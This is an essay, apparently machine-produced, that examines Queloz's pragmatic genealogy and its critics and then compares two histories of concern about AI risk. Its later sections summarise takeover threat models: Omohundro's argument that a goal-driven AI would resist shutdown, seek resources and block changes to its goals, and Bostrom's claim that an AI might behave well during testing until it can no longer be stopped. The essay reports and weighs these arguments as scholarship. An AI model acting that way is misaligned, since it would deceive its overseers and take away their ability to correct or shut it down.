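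Srinivasan would admit the circularity but deny that the critic has produced anything like the optometrist's results. An eye test compares what the patient sees with colours that other people can identify. A history of moral beliefs makes no such comparison, because there is no agreed list of moral truths. This weakens the case for calling the beliefs unreliable, but it also leaves the believer with no independent way to check them. She can often find such a check for factual beliefs. People who say they were lucky to be born after Darwin can point to fossils and the distribution of species, which someone with a quite different upbringing can also examine.

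## Queloz's general argument and the objections to it

A belief can be supported by showing that it has a truth-tracking origin. Hume defended property, Craig the concept of knowledge and Williams truthfulness in a different way, by arguing that people need them. In *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, Queloz treats these defences as examples of a single method, pragmatic genealogy, and states the method's argument in a general form, so that critics can test each step.

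### The argument step by step

Queloz's argument starts with an imaginary group and concludes that real people have a reason to keep a "conceptual practice", his term for a community's habit of letting an idea guide what its members think and do. The table gives his premises (P) and conclusions (C), slightly reworded. The example is the idea of a turn, as in "it's my turn".

| Step | General claim | Taking turns |
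|---|---|---|
| P1 | In a model group, basic needs and circumstances create a practical problem. | Forty villagers want water every morning, but only one can use the well at a time, so they fight. |
| P2 | The group therefore needs a solution. | They need a settled order. |
| P3 | A certain conceptual practice would provide one. | If they gave the next turn to whoever arrived first, they would have an order. |
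| P4 | The practice could develop from abilities people already have. | They can see who came first, remember it and complain when someone pushes in. |
| C1 | So, circumstances permitting, the group would very probably develop it. | The villagers would probably start taking turns. |
| C2 | So it is rational for the group to engage in it for this purpose. | They would welcome turns if somebody suggested them. |
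| P5 | Our own group has closely similar needs and circumstances. | More people want to see a bank clerk than the clerk can serve at once. |
| C3 | So it is rational for us to engage in our nearest equivalent. | It is rational for us to queue. |
| C4 | So the best explanation of why we do so is that it serves this purpose. | We queue because it settles who goes next without a fight. |
| C5 | So we have a prima facie reason to continue. | We have some reason to go on queuing. |

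A prima facie reason is one that other considerations may outweigh. In an emergency department, for example, having waited longer is a reason to be treated sooner, but nurses still treat the sickest patients first.

Queloz calls P5 the argument's "soft underbelly", because the model group's problem may not be ours. C1 is also less secure than it looks, because the villagers might draw lots or let the strongest go first, or the idea of a turn might never occur to them. Smyth (2023) points out in *Purity and Practical Reason* that societies can go without something useful, such as equality between men and women, for thousands of years when their other practices work against it.

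C4 is about why people queue, whereas C5 is about whether they should continue. Suppose historians discovered that shopkeepers taught customers to queue to keep them looking at the goods longer. C4 would then be doubtful, but people would still have a reason to queue as long as queuing prevents fights. So Queloz could give up C4 and still infer C5 from C3. This matters because some objections to his argument are mainly objections to C4.

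### What a practice is for

Queloz has to explain what it means for a practice to serve a purpose or, as he puts it, to have a point. On one theory, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts are common today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Hearts also make a noise, but the noise does not explain why animals still have them. Queloz thinks this theory is unsuitable for someone deciding whether to keep an idea. A mad king might introduce a practice on a whim, and his subjects might find that it met an important need. They would then have reason to keep the practice, even though it had no record of past success.

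Another theory identifies a thing's function with its contribution to some larger system. On this view, bees have the function of making honey if we are interested in honey production, and of pollinating wormwood if we are interested in absinthe. Queloz wants functions to depend less on what we happen to be interested in. He says a practice has a point if it tends to have an effect that tends to satisfy a need of the people who engage in it. He argues that needs are more objective than wants because people cannot decide what to need and can need something without knowing it.

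Queloz distinguishes the claim that a practice has a point now, which does not concern the past, from two more ambitious claims. The first is that the practice is resilient, meaning that if people began to abandon it, the unmet need would drive them back to it. The second, which does require historical evidence, is that the practice has lasted because it met the need. Craig made the second claim about the concept of knowledge, and accepted that he had to suppose that real societies had the needs he described. Queloz admits that Craig offers rather little evidence of this, but replies that we can criticise how Craig used his model without thinking less of the model.

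### Practices that need other motives

People who queue usually know what queuing is for, and that is why they do it. Honesty between Williams's villagers is different, because they benefit from it only if they care about more than the benefit. Queloz's name for this is self-effacing functionality. In the chapter *When Genealogy Is Called For*, he says that a practice has it if:

1. the practice is useful to the people who engage in it;
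2. their motives for engaging in it do not depend on its being useful on each occasion;
3. it would be unstable or ineffective if their motives did depend on this;
4. the third condition explains the second.

The fourth condition excludes cases in which people have forgotten a practice's use. For example, a community's eating habits may suit the local climate, although people now follow them for religious reasons. The habits would work just as well if people remembered the original use. Queloz also distinguishes self-effacing practices from those that people would abandon if they understood them, such as a custom that benefits a small class at everyone else's expense. People can learn what a self-effacing practice does for them and continue it with confidence, as long as its usefulness does not become their main motive.

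Queloz thinks such cases show why philosophers need genealogies. Fricker, who had used the method herself, later proposed a simpler one that she calls paradigm-based explanation. She starts from a central example of a practice as it exists now and asks what it is for, without using an imaginary society or a history. Her central example of blame is a wronged person telling the wrongdoer, with feeling, that he is at fault. She thinks the point of this is to bring their moral sensibilities into line. She then tries to show that other kinds of blame, such as blaming oneself or an absent third party, serve the same purpose in different ways.

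Queloz objects that someone who studied only actual cases of loyalty could see that members of a group are loyal and that the group benefits, but not that the group would lose this benefit if its members were loyal only for the sake of it. To see that, the person would have to imagine people with purely practical motives and ask whether they would stay loyal. This is a good argument for using a thought experiment, but it is less clear that it has to be a genealogy. Fricker could start from loyalty as it is now and ask what would happen if people's motives changed. Queloz acknowledges that his objection is strongest if Fricker restricts herself very strictly to actual cases.

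Queloz has another argument, which covers practices that lack a central example. Nietzsche found so many purposes in punishment that picking one case as typical would be arbitrary. Queloz says a genealogist can explain how such a practice became so varied by constructing a simple prototype and then adding more local needs in stages. The prototype does not have to survive as the core of the present practice. He compares some practices to a snowball that hits an obstacle and breaks into pieces, which roll on and grow into new shapes. Together the pieces may do what the original did, although none of them resembles it.

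In 2024 the journal *Analysis* published critical notices of Queloz's book by Cheryl Misak, Alexander Prescott-Couch and Paul Roth. In his reply, *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering*, Queloz answers the charge that he has a "stingy axiology", meaning that he recognises too few kinds of value. He can answer at least part of this charge by appealing to self-effacing functionality. In the book he compares needs to eyes, which determine what a person can see without appearing in what she sees. So people can value things for more than their usefulness, as Williams's villagers value honesty. This doesn't show that everything worth valuing meets a need, and a reader who loves poetry may doubt that it has to. Queloz agrees that it would be a mistake to dismiss Romantic poetry because it does nothing for biological fitness.

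### Hunting and continuity failure

A practice that would meet a need in the model may not meet one now. Smyth calls the mistake of overlooking this "continuity failure" and illustrates it with hunting. People in a state of nature need a reliable source of food and are able to hunt, so they probably will. Modern Westerners also need food, live in groups and make tools. Most of them live within half a day's walk of wild animals, and some of them hunt. If these similarities were enough for P5, we would have to conclude that hunting in rich countries serves to supply food. But food there is abundant, and hardly anyone needs to hunt to get it.

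Smyth had raised the general problem in an earlier paper, so Queloz had already tried to answer it. He makes P5 more likely to be true in two ways. He describes the model's circumstances so generally that they fit almost any society, and he derives the need for a practice from needs that nobody disputes. Whatever people eat or build, for example, they will need information about where to find things and ways to avoid fighting over them. Someone who doubts that she needs the concept of knowledge will hardly doubt that she needs to locate water. Queloz therefore says that these genealogies offer an argument for continuity between the model and the present rather than assuming it.

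Smyth replies that general descriptions cause the mistake about hunting. "They need food and there are animals" is true of both modern consumers and the people in the model, but it does not explain why the people in the model would hunt. They would hunt because food is scarce and nobody else will provide it. Smyth therefore rewrites P5 to require that our needs and circumstances match those of the model *at the level of description that makes the model work*. The description must now include scarcity, so it no longer fits modern consumers.

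The amended premise also gives sensible results for turn-taking. Villagers would start taking turns because several people want to use the well at once and nobody has the authority to decide between them, not merely because people want things. Strangers at a bus stop are in the same situation, but patients at a clinic where everyone has an appointment are not.

Smyth says his only objection to the method at this point is that it now requires much more evidence. Queloz has little reason to reject the amendment, since he says that the conditions that give a practice its point in the model must also hold in our society. They still disagree about how often those conditions hold. Smyth thinks they often don't, because the model groups are small and their members meet face to face, whereas modern societies are vast. He points out that Hume brought in politicians to help maintain respect for property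 in larger societies. This makes Hume's model more realistic, but Smyth argues that it should also have changed Hume's conclusion, because the story now includes both equals who serve one another's needs and powerful people who teach others to respect property, perhaps for reasons of their own.

Not every genealogy is weaker when applied to a large society, though. Craig's relies on the need for good informants, which probably grows as people come to depend on specialists they have never met.

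### Needs that only some societies have

Queloz can also avoid continuity failure by modelling a problem that is specifically ours. His example is *The Three Branches* (2013), in which Christoph Möllers asks why modern states divide power between a legislature, an executive and courts. Möllers answers that citizens want to govern themselves collectively but also to control their own lives. The legislature and executive serve the first aim and the courts the second, so the conflict between these aims can continue within the system. Möllers uses this account to defend the separation of powers against the suspicion that it is a relic, and to criticise states in which it works badly. Most human societies have had no state, but people in modern states still face the problem.

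Critics may dispute whether people really have the needs in such a model. In *From Freedom to Liberty*, Williams considers the argument that liberalism is justified because human beings need autonomy. He thinks liberals who argue this way would be congratulating themselves, since only they believe in so demanding a need. He starts instead from what he calls primitive freedom, which means doing what one wants without obstruction by others. Hardly anyone is indifferent to this. People who pursue what they want get in each other's way, so they need an authority to settle where one person's freedom ends and another's begins. But an authority that merely forces people to obey is no better than a successful bandit, so it has to explain why it may coerce them.

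Rulers once gave religious explanations, among others, for restricting what people wanted to do. Williams thinks that modern people have learned too much history to believe many of these explanations, which leaves governments with fewer ways to justify such restrictions. Liberty therefore matters more to modern people than it did to their ancestors.

In 2000 Williams had denied that liberals won an argument with supporters of the hierarchical order that preceded liberalism. This later story gives liberals some support even if they won no such argument. But it is not neutral, because Williams counts the loss of the old explanations as a gain in truthfulness, while a royalist who still thinks God appointed the king would call it a loss of faith. Queloz says that the method cannot put such needs beyond dispute, but can help people understand what they are disputing.

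### Whether the model does any work

Smyth's next objection is that pragmatic genealogy reduces to ordinary empirical inquiry. To check his amended P5, a philosopher must learn a great deal about her own society. If that society matches the model in every relevant respect, she can draw the same conclusions from it directly, so Smyth sees no reason to begin with a model.

He recommends what he calls nonideal empirical genealogy. The inquirer looks for evidence that a practice exists largely because it has a certain effect, and describes how the effect keeps the practice going. She then asks whether she would value the effect if she were fully informed. If so, she has reason to support the practice, and if she would disvalue the effect, she has reason to oppose it.

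Smyth's example is *The Racial Contract* by the philosopher Charles Mills. On Mills's account, Europeans stood to profit from slavery and colonial conquest, but their religion seemed to forbid both. The belief that other peoples were biologically inferior let them continue with a clear conscience. Mills bases this account on documents and other historical research.

Defenders of pragmatic genealogy have compared it to modelling in science, but Smyth thinks the comparison makes it look worse. Astronomers can treat planets as perfect spheres because they can work out from the laws of gravity and motion that the error will not matter. Nobody has comparable laws of society from which a philosopher could work out which facts about slavery or government she can safely leave out.

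Part of Queloz's 2024 reply to Misak, Prescott-Couch and Roth also bears on Smyth's objection. He argues that it is a mistake to regard a pragmatic genealogy as a fiction or model *as opposed to* a historical explanation, because the two are not sharply separate. In the book, he also says that historical findings should guide how a model is built and can count against it. If historians discovered that ideas of property or knowledge were very recent or confined to a few societies, he would conclude that Hume's and Craig's models were inadequate, at least by themselves.

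This means the models can be checked against evidence, but they still aren't evidence themselves. In Reichenbach's terms, they seem to belong to the context of discovery. Someone who has imagined the villagers at the well knows to ask whether queues prevent fights, but she has to watch real queues to find out. Queloz sometimes claims little more than this. He compares studying a model to looking at a sample morel before searching for others, which are hard to see on the forest floor. Smyth would reply that a forager who studies the wrong mushroom will pick the wrong ones. He thinks a simple model can give philosophers confidence in a hypothesis that deserves none.

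The objection is also stronger against some genealogies than others. Smyth allows that a model might help us understand concepts whose history we know little about, but he suspects there are very few. His examples of practices with detailed histories are property, the division of labour, gender, economic class and government, but not knowledge or truthfulness. Historians can trace how people's standards for knowledge and truthfulness changed, as Williams did with Greek ideas about the past, but they have no records of people who were just beginning to distinguish those who know from those who don't.

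Smyth denies that self-effacing practices are an exception. Many people in the slave trade sincerely believed that Africans were inferior, he says, and the belief would not have served its function if they had seen it as a convenient way to get rich. Mills could describe this gap between motive and function without a model. But the belief is not self-effacing in Queloz's sense, because learning its function gives people a reason to abandon it, whereas learning the function of loyalty does not. Historians might also be able to show that loyalty depends on other motives, perhaps by comparing armies that fought for a cause with armies that fought for pay, so a model is most useful where they have no such comparison to make.

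### The elves

Smyth's third objection is a story that fits Queloz's form and leads to an absurd conclusion. About two hundred elves, whose skin comes in five colours, live together where resources are scarce. They take turns at every job, so nobody becomes good at anything and supplies often run out. One elf proposes that each of them should specialise. Another asks how they will decide who does what, and a third suggests that green elves should hunt and fish, red elves look after children, brown elves heal the sick, and so on. The elves adopt the plan and prosper.

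This appears to satisfy P1 to P4 and so lead to C1 and C2. As for P5, modern societies also need a division of labour, human beings also differ in skin colour, and in many Western countries people of some races are more likely than others to hold certain jobs. By C4 and C5, the best explanation of racial concepts would be that they help to divide labour, and people would have a reason to keep them. Smyth finds this conclusion silly and offensive, and expects everyone else to reject it too.

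Smyth says it would be obtuse to look for some difference between the elves' world and ours. He thinks we can learn nothing about race from the elves, because historians and philosophers such as Mills have already studied where racial concepts came from. C4 requires the *best* explanation, and Smyth cannot see how a simplified model could explain a practice better than a detailed history of it.

Queloz could agree that C4 is false in this case. That would stop the argument before C5 but would concede much of what Smyth wants, since we know this from history and not from anything in the model. It would also confirm that C4 does not follow from the earlier steps.

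A better reply is that the story fails even as a defence of the elves' own practice. Their problem is that nobody specialises. Sorting themselves by colour solves it, but so would drawing lots, and letting each elf do what she is good at would probably work better. The story gives them a reason to divide their labour but no reason to do it by colour. By Queloz's own account, a vindication should give people reasons to prefer a practice to its rivals, but the argument from P1 to C5 doesn't compare the practice with any rivals. If Queloz added that comparison, the elves' story would no longer vindicate racial concepts.

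The addition would make vindication harder. Drawing lots might settle the order at the well as peacefully as first come, first served, so the villagers' story supports having some fair order more strongly than it supports queues. The addition would weaken Craig's account of knowledge less, because it is hard to think of another concept that would serve the same purpose.

Prescott-Couch (2024) raised a related worry that needs do not determine the content of the concepts meant to meet them. Queloz replies that his main aim is to explain the concepts people already have, not to specify new ones. In the same reply, he contrasts his project, which he calls reverse-engineering, with conceptual engineering, in which philosophers try to design better concepts. Roth (2024), in *Made or Found?*, discusses the book's more ambitious side, including whether genealogies can justify or debunk norms and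 whether reverse-engineering can ease the pressures created by troubled concepts we have inherited.

Queloz's reply to Prescott-Couch works if the aim is to explain a practice. A historian who knows that people needed some way to divide labour can look at the record to find out why they chose one way over another. But C5 is the claim that people have reason to continue a practice. If several practices would meet the need equally well, the need gives people no reason to keep the one they have rather than switch to another, although the trouble of changing might.

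### Whose needs

In C2 and C3, Queloz says that a practice is rational for a *group*. Smyth objects that people, not societies, have reasons, and that a practice may serve a society's need for order while ruining the lives of some of its members. Suppose the law of property allows some people to own others. Smyth argues that an enslaved person would have more of his basic needs met in the disorder that Hume imagines existed before property, so Hume's story gives the enslaved person no reason to support the institution.

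Someone might answer that even an enslaved person has a prima facie reason to support the practice, since he gains a little from living in a stable society. Smyth thinks this will sound hollow to a person who sleeps on the ground in chains. He grants that the enslaved person might have a very weak reason, but says he would not be irrational to ignore it. Smyth also objects to Queloz's remark that models cut out "noise", such as conditions that temporarily prevent a practice from serving its point. He says the enslaved person's condition is strong evidence that Hume's story is too optimistic to be complete, rather than noise.

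Queloz can accept much of this. He says a pragmatic genealogist asks *who* has reason to use an idea, and which needs give them that reason. He also warns that an idea may turn out to solve a problem that other people face "in oppressing us". In a 2022 paper that Smyth quotes, Queloz connects a person's reasons for accepting a concept with the needs and aims she would still endorse on reflection. By that standard, C5 should name the people it applies to. For example, a genealogy of property might vindicate property for slave traders but not for the people they sell.

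Queloz's advice to examine one practice at a time also helps. The enslaved person has no reason to support property in human beings but may have good reason to want property in other things. If his master takes his wages, he can object that the money is his. A genealogist who defended "property" as a single practice would miss this difference. But nobody in Hume's model owns anybody else, so the model would not lead anyone to separate the two kinds of property. A philosopher learns that she needs to separate them by studying societies that had slaves, as Smyth recommends.

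Most cases are less extreme. A queue favours people who can arrive early and stand for a long time, even though it seems to treat everyone alike. A parent with a job and a small child might prefer appointments. Smyth argues more generally that none of us can tell from a model whether we are among the people a practice serves.

### Justification or excuse

In 2024, Francesco Testini asked whether such an argument justifies a practice or merely excuses it. Justifying what people do means showing that it is right, or at least acceptable, whereas excusing it means admitting that it is bad but denying that they are to blame. Smyth considers Testini more careful than Williams, Craig or Queloz about the method's possible shortcomings.

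Blood revenge shows why the difference matters. Imagine a region with no police or courts, where families avenge any member who is killed. Everyone needs protection, and the threat of revenge discourages attackers. People already have the anger and family loyalty that the practice requires. The practice fits P1 to P4, so by the argument it is rational for the group. If a region like this exists today, P5 is also true of it, and by C5 its inhabitants have a prima facie reason to continue the practice.

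Many people would accept every step and still think the story only excuses the families. Taking turns at a well needs no excuse, but revenge kills people who have done nothing except belong to the wrong family, and it is the best available protection only because something else has gone wrong.

Queloz's formal argument has no step that separates these cases, but in *When Genealogy Is Called For* he suggests that a genealogist ask whether a need is unavoidable or whether people could get rid of it by changing their circumstances. People will always need protection from violence, but they need revenge to provide it only while they have no courts. Queloz adds that changing the circumstances is often possible only in theory, in which case people cannot do without a practice even though it was never inevitable.

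The answer may also depend on who is asking. One family cannot set up a court, and if it gives up revenge while its neighbours do not, its members may be killed. A government that could provide courts can use the genealogy to understand why the families take revenge, and perhaps to decide not to punish them harshly for what they did before the courts existed. But it cannot use the genealogy to justify leaving them without courts.

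## Two histories of concern about AI risk

Concern about AI risk is the view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and that this deserves serious effort now. At least part of this view can be false, because it includes a prediction, whereas queues and courts can only serve people well or badly. Critics have traced the view to eugenics through several overlapping movements in California and Oxford. Its supporters can begin its history instead with a letter Samuel Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

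### The TESCREAL critique

In April 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. They wanted to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual work people do. They attribute the effort to seven ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. Torres, who spent ten years in these movements and worked on AI safety, had published an article in *Truthdig* the year before, "The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares", describing how the ideologies grew out of one another.

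Torres starts with transhumanism, the project of using technology to turn human beings into longer-lived and more intelligent "posthumans". The biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, was an early advocate. From the late 1980s transhumanists organised as Extropians, including Nick Bostrom, later a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Singularitarians hoped that self-improving machines would create the posthuman future, and cosmists imagined spreading it through the universe. Yudkowsky founded the website LessWrong in 2009, and the Rationalists who gathered there tried to improve their reasoning.

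Torres describes effective altruists as Rationalists who turned to ethics and tried to calculate how to do the most good. Some became longtermists, reasoning that the future could contain vastly more people than the present (Bostrom's figure was at least 10^58 digital people), so protecting it should come first. According to Torres, longtermists then pioneered the field of AI safety to make sure AGI would bring about this future and not destroy it. This account oversimplifies in places, because effective altruism also grew out of campaigns to give money to the world's poor, which owe more to the philosopher Peter Singer than to LessWrong.

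According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one bundle because of their common ancestry, overlapping membership, belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and funding from billionaires. Some of the evidence about attitudes is damning. Bostrom once wrote to the Extropian mailing list that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Torres, who found the email, says that Bostrom apologised for a slur in it but did not withdraw the claim. Bostrom also listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children as a threat to humanity's future, a standard fear among eugenicists.

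Gebru and Torres also draw a conclusion from the ancestry itself. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their thesis that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from Anglo-American eugenics, and that "as a result" racism, sexism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement, which builds systems that harm marginalized groups. Ancestry alone does not establish this causal link. A language model may produce racist text because its developers trained it on racist text, whether or not they had ever heard of Huxley. To show that the movement inherited these attitudes, a historian would have to trace them from one group to the next, as Torres partly does with Bostrom.

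The thesis is mainly about why people build AGI, and only indirectly about why some fear it. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres says that the profit motive is at most half the explanation and that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. This is plausible for the companies. Some founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, had a long history in these circles, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, later helped to found two organisations concerned with existential risk. Torres adds that many people who work for AI companies reject this worldview or don't know how close they are to it.

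Other arguments in the critique don't depend on ancestry, and an engineer could assess them without knowing any history. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because testers have to know what a system is for before they can decide what counts as safe. They recommend building systems with a defined purpose. They also object to the resources that large models consume, and say that companies use talk of existential danger to present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for harm they are already doing.

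In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts part of the critique. Brennan compares the bundle to liberal democracy, whose assumptions Republicans and Democrats share while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky both expect AI to transform the world, but Andreessen wants to speed it up and Yudkowsky wants to stop it, so their common ancestry can't be what makes Yudkowsky afraid. Brennan also says that it is not unusual for effective altruists to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that Torres's real disagreement with longtermists is over the factual question of whether AI might drive humanity extinct within decades.

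Torres has a better point about definitions. Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers anything that would permanently prevent humanity from reaching its potential, and his followers often take that potential to include becoming posthuman. On this definition, a million years of contented ordinary human life might count as a catastrophe. Torres warns that people who hear the term think they are being asked only to prevent everyone's death. This warning applies to concern about AI risk when someone defends it in Bostrom's terms, but not when someone is simply afraid that machines will kill people.

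### Money and the culture of AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), in the same issue of First Monday, studies how the field recruits people and produces knowledge. It describes the field's members as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. It examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group on Bostrom's book, take career advice from the community, get a job at an AI company and then read safety research on the community's forums.

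Ahmed began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field through his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the fund's grants paid for computer science professors to take time off teaching, and that the recipients did not look into the ideas behind the money. When she presented the work at Princeton, someone asked whether researchers in the field customarily disclosed their funding, as those paid by tobacco companies are expected to do. She says she has instead seen people on forums advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

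Ahmed and her colleagues say people need to understand the field's culture to evaluate its claims, but they do not conclude from this that the claims are wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on their study to warn of a monoculture in which researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation and outsiders cannot easily challenge them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly complains that researchers who built their own institutions outside the universities may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

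Some of the money has gone to critics. Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest funder, held an essay contest inviting challenges to its views about AI, which drew 135 entries. It gave a separate prize of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) debated threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. A funder that wanted only agreement would probably not have rewarded such work. But a field still depends heavily on one funder's judgement when that funder pays for both the research and the criticism.

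The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, covers some of the same history in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He finds an "ideology of technological salvation" behind Silicon Valley's hopes for AI and space, and traces it through transhumanism, Russian cosmism and science fiction. He uses the history mostly to explain the ideology's appeal. It offers an escape from death and gives very rich people a noble reason to become richer. He uses science to argue that the predictions are wrong, because Mars has poisonous soil and too much radiation, exponential growth always stops, and intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing in itself. Only the last two objections count against concern about AI risk, and they would be just as strong if the ideology had a respectable past.

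### From Butler to Good

Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In his letter, "Darwin among the Machines", he applied Darwin's theory to machines. He wrote that machines evolve much faster than animals because people keep the ones that work best and improve on them. Small watches, for example, developed from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century, and he thought they might one day replace clocks. He added that machines increasingly regulate themselves and that people spend more and more of their lives tending them. Butler concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", who will keep us much as we keep horses and dogs, and he called for the destruction of every machine. He was at least half joking. He expanded the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines.

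Butler's letter appeared two years before Francis Galton's first articles on hereditary talent and twenty years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". The fear that machines will replace people therefore cannot have started with eugenics, though Butler and Galton were both working out what Darwin's theory implied for human beings.

In a 1951 talk in Manchester called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the mathematician Alan Turing argued that a machine could learn from experience, and that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, and he cited *Erewhon* for the idea. In a BBC talk the same year, he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power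 at strategic moments, though even then we would feel humbled as a species. He gave no reason why machines would want control, and seems to have thought that superior intelligence would be enough.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener offered a different reason for worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Arthur Samuel had written a computer program that learned to beat him at draughts, so Wiener knew that a machine could surpass its designer at a task. He feared that such a machine would pursue the goal people gave it, even when that was not quite what they wanted, and would act too fast for them to intervene. For example, a machine that generals had trained on war games might win a nuclear war on points at the cost of their own country's survival. Wiener compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation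 for their son's death.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* takes from Wiener's essay a warning that capable machines may come to question human control and reverse it. Wiener does say that a very intelligent slave makes a poor slave, and that as machines improve, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer", which he calls the catastrophe foreseen by Butler. But his more original warning, about badly chosen goals, applies even to machines that never question human control.

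In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, added an argument about speed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

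The argument rests on the assumption, which Becker rejects, that each improvement makes the next one no harder to find. Good also thought that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. His article opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine soon, so it is as plausible a source for the singularitarians' hopes as for Yudkowsky's fears.

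### Omohundro, Bostrom and the transhumanists

Turing had not explained why a machine would want control. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro tried to do so in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagines a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If it can reason about its own future, it can work out that it will not be able to play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better, and to stop anyone from giving it a different goal, since it would then play less chess. None of this requires the robot to feel hatred or ambition. Omohundro relies on the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. That theory assumes an agent that consistently pursues a fixed goal, and his argument is strongest for machines that do so. Its implications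 are less clear for a system whose goals are vague or change with its instructions.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined these ideas into the version most people now know. He argued that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so we cannot assume that a very intelligent machine would be kind or wise. Following Omohundro, he argued that machines with very different goals would all find survival and resources useful. He took from Good the idea that a machine might improve itself so quickly that nobody could correct a mistake. He added that good behaviour during testing might be misleading, because a machine that expected people to shut it down for misbehaving would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could. His best-known example is a machine told to make paperclips that converts the Earth into them.

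Bostrom had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Omohundro thanked Yudkowsky and other members of the same circles for their comments. Supporters who go straight from Wiener and Good to the scientists of the 2020s leave out the people who did much of the work in between, many of whom were transhumanists. Torres's history, however, starts too late to include the earlier writers, and it gets at least one date wrong. Torres says some people began to worry as AGI came closer, but Yudkowsky, who helped found an institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligent AI, was already writing in 2001 about how to make it safe, when hardly anybody thought AGI was close.

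The supporters' list also makes the idea look more widely shared than it was. Turing and Wiener had both read Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Bostrom drew on Good and Omohundro, so the six did not reach the same conclusion independently. If historians looked for early writers on computers who were not worried, they would find many more.

### Extinction and apocalypse

The historian Thomas Moynihan puts these fears in a longer history in *X-Risk* (2020). He argues that although people have always told stories about the end of the world, the idea of human extinction is only a few centuries old. Many earlier European thinkers assumed that nature realises every possible form of life. They concluded that if a species disappeared in one place, even our own, it must survive somewhere else or return later. The assumption became hard to defend around 1800, after Georges Cuvier used fossils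 to show that species had vanished for good. Writers could then imagine a universe that went on without anyone in it.

Moynihan contrasts this with religious apocalypse. A Christian who expects the Last Judgement expects history to end with its meaning revealed, whereas extinction would leave nobody for whom anything had meaning. If he is right, the comparison that Gebru and Torres draw between AI risk concern and religious belief in the end times fits people who expect AI to bring either paradise or damnation, but not someone who worries about AI as an astronomer worries about asteroids. Moynihan is not a detached observer, since he has worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford. He also presents the history as one in which people discovered that nothing guarantees their survival.

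### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. For most of their careers, none of them campaigned about the risk of human extinction from AI. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He said he had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he no longer thought so.

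Hinton gave two main reasons. Recent language models could do things he had thought were far off, such as explaining why a joke is funny. He had also concluded that digital systems have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it immediately by copying the changes in their connections, whereas people have to teach one another slowly in words. Turing had imagined machines that improved by talking to one another, and Hinton was describing a faster way for machines to learn from each other.

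Bengio changed his mind in the same year. He had known the arguments about dangerous AI but thought that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. After using ChatGPT, he revised his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. He also described thinking about his children and grandchild, and suggested that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work could do great harm. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported that when he wrote about how "rogue" AI might arise, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, and mentioned that he had cited Bostrom. Bengio had taken some of his arguments from that tradition, but by his own account he changed his mind because using ChatGPT led him to expect that they would matter sooner.

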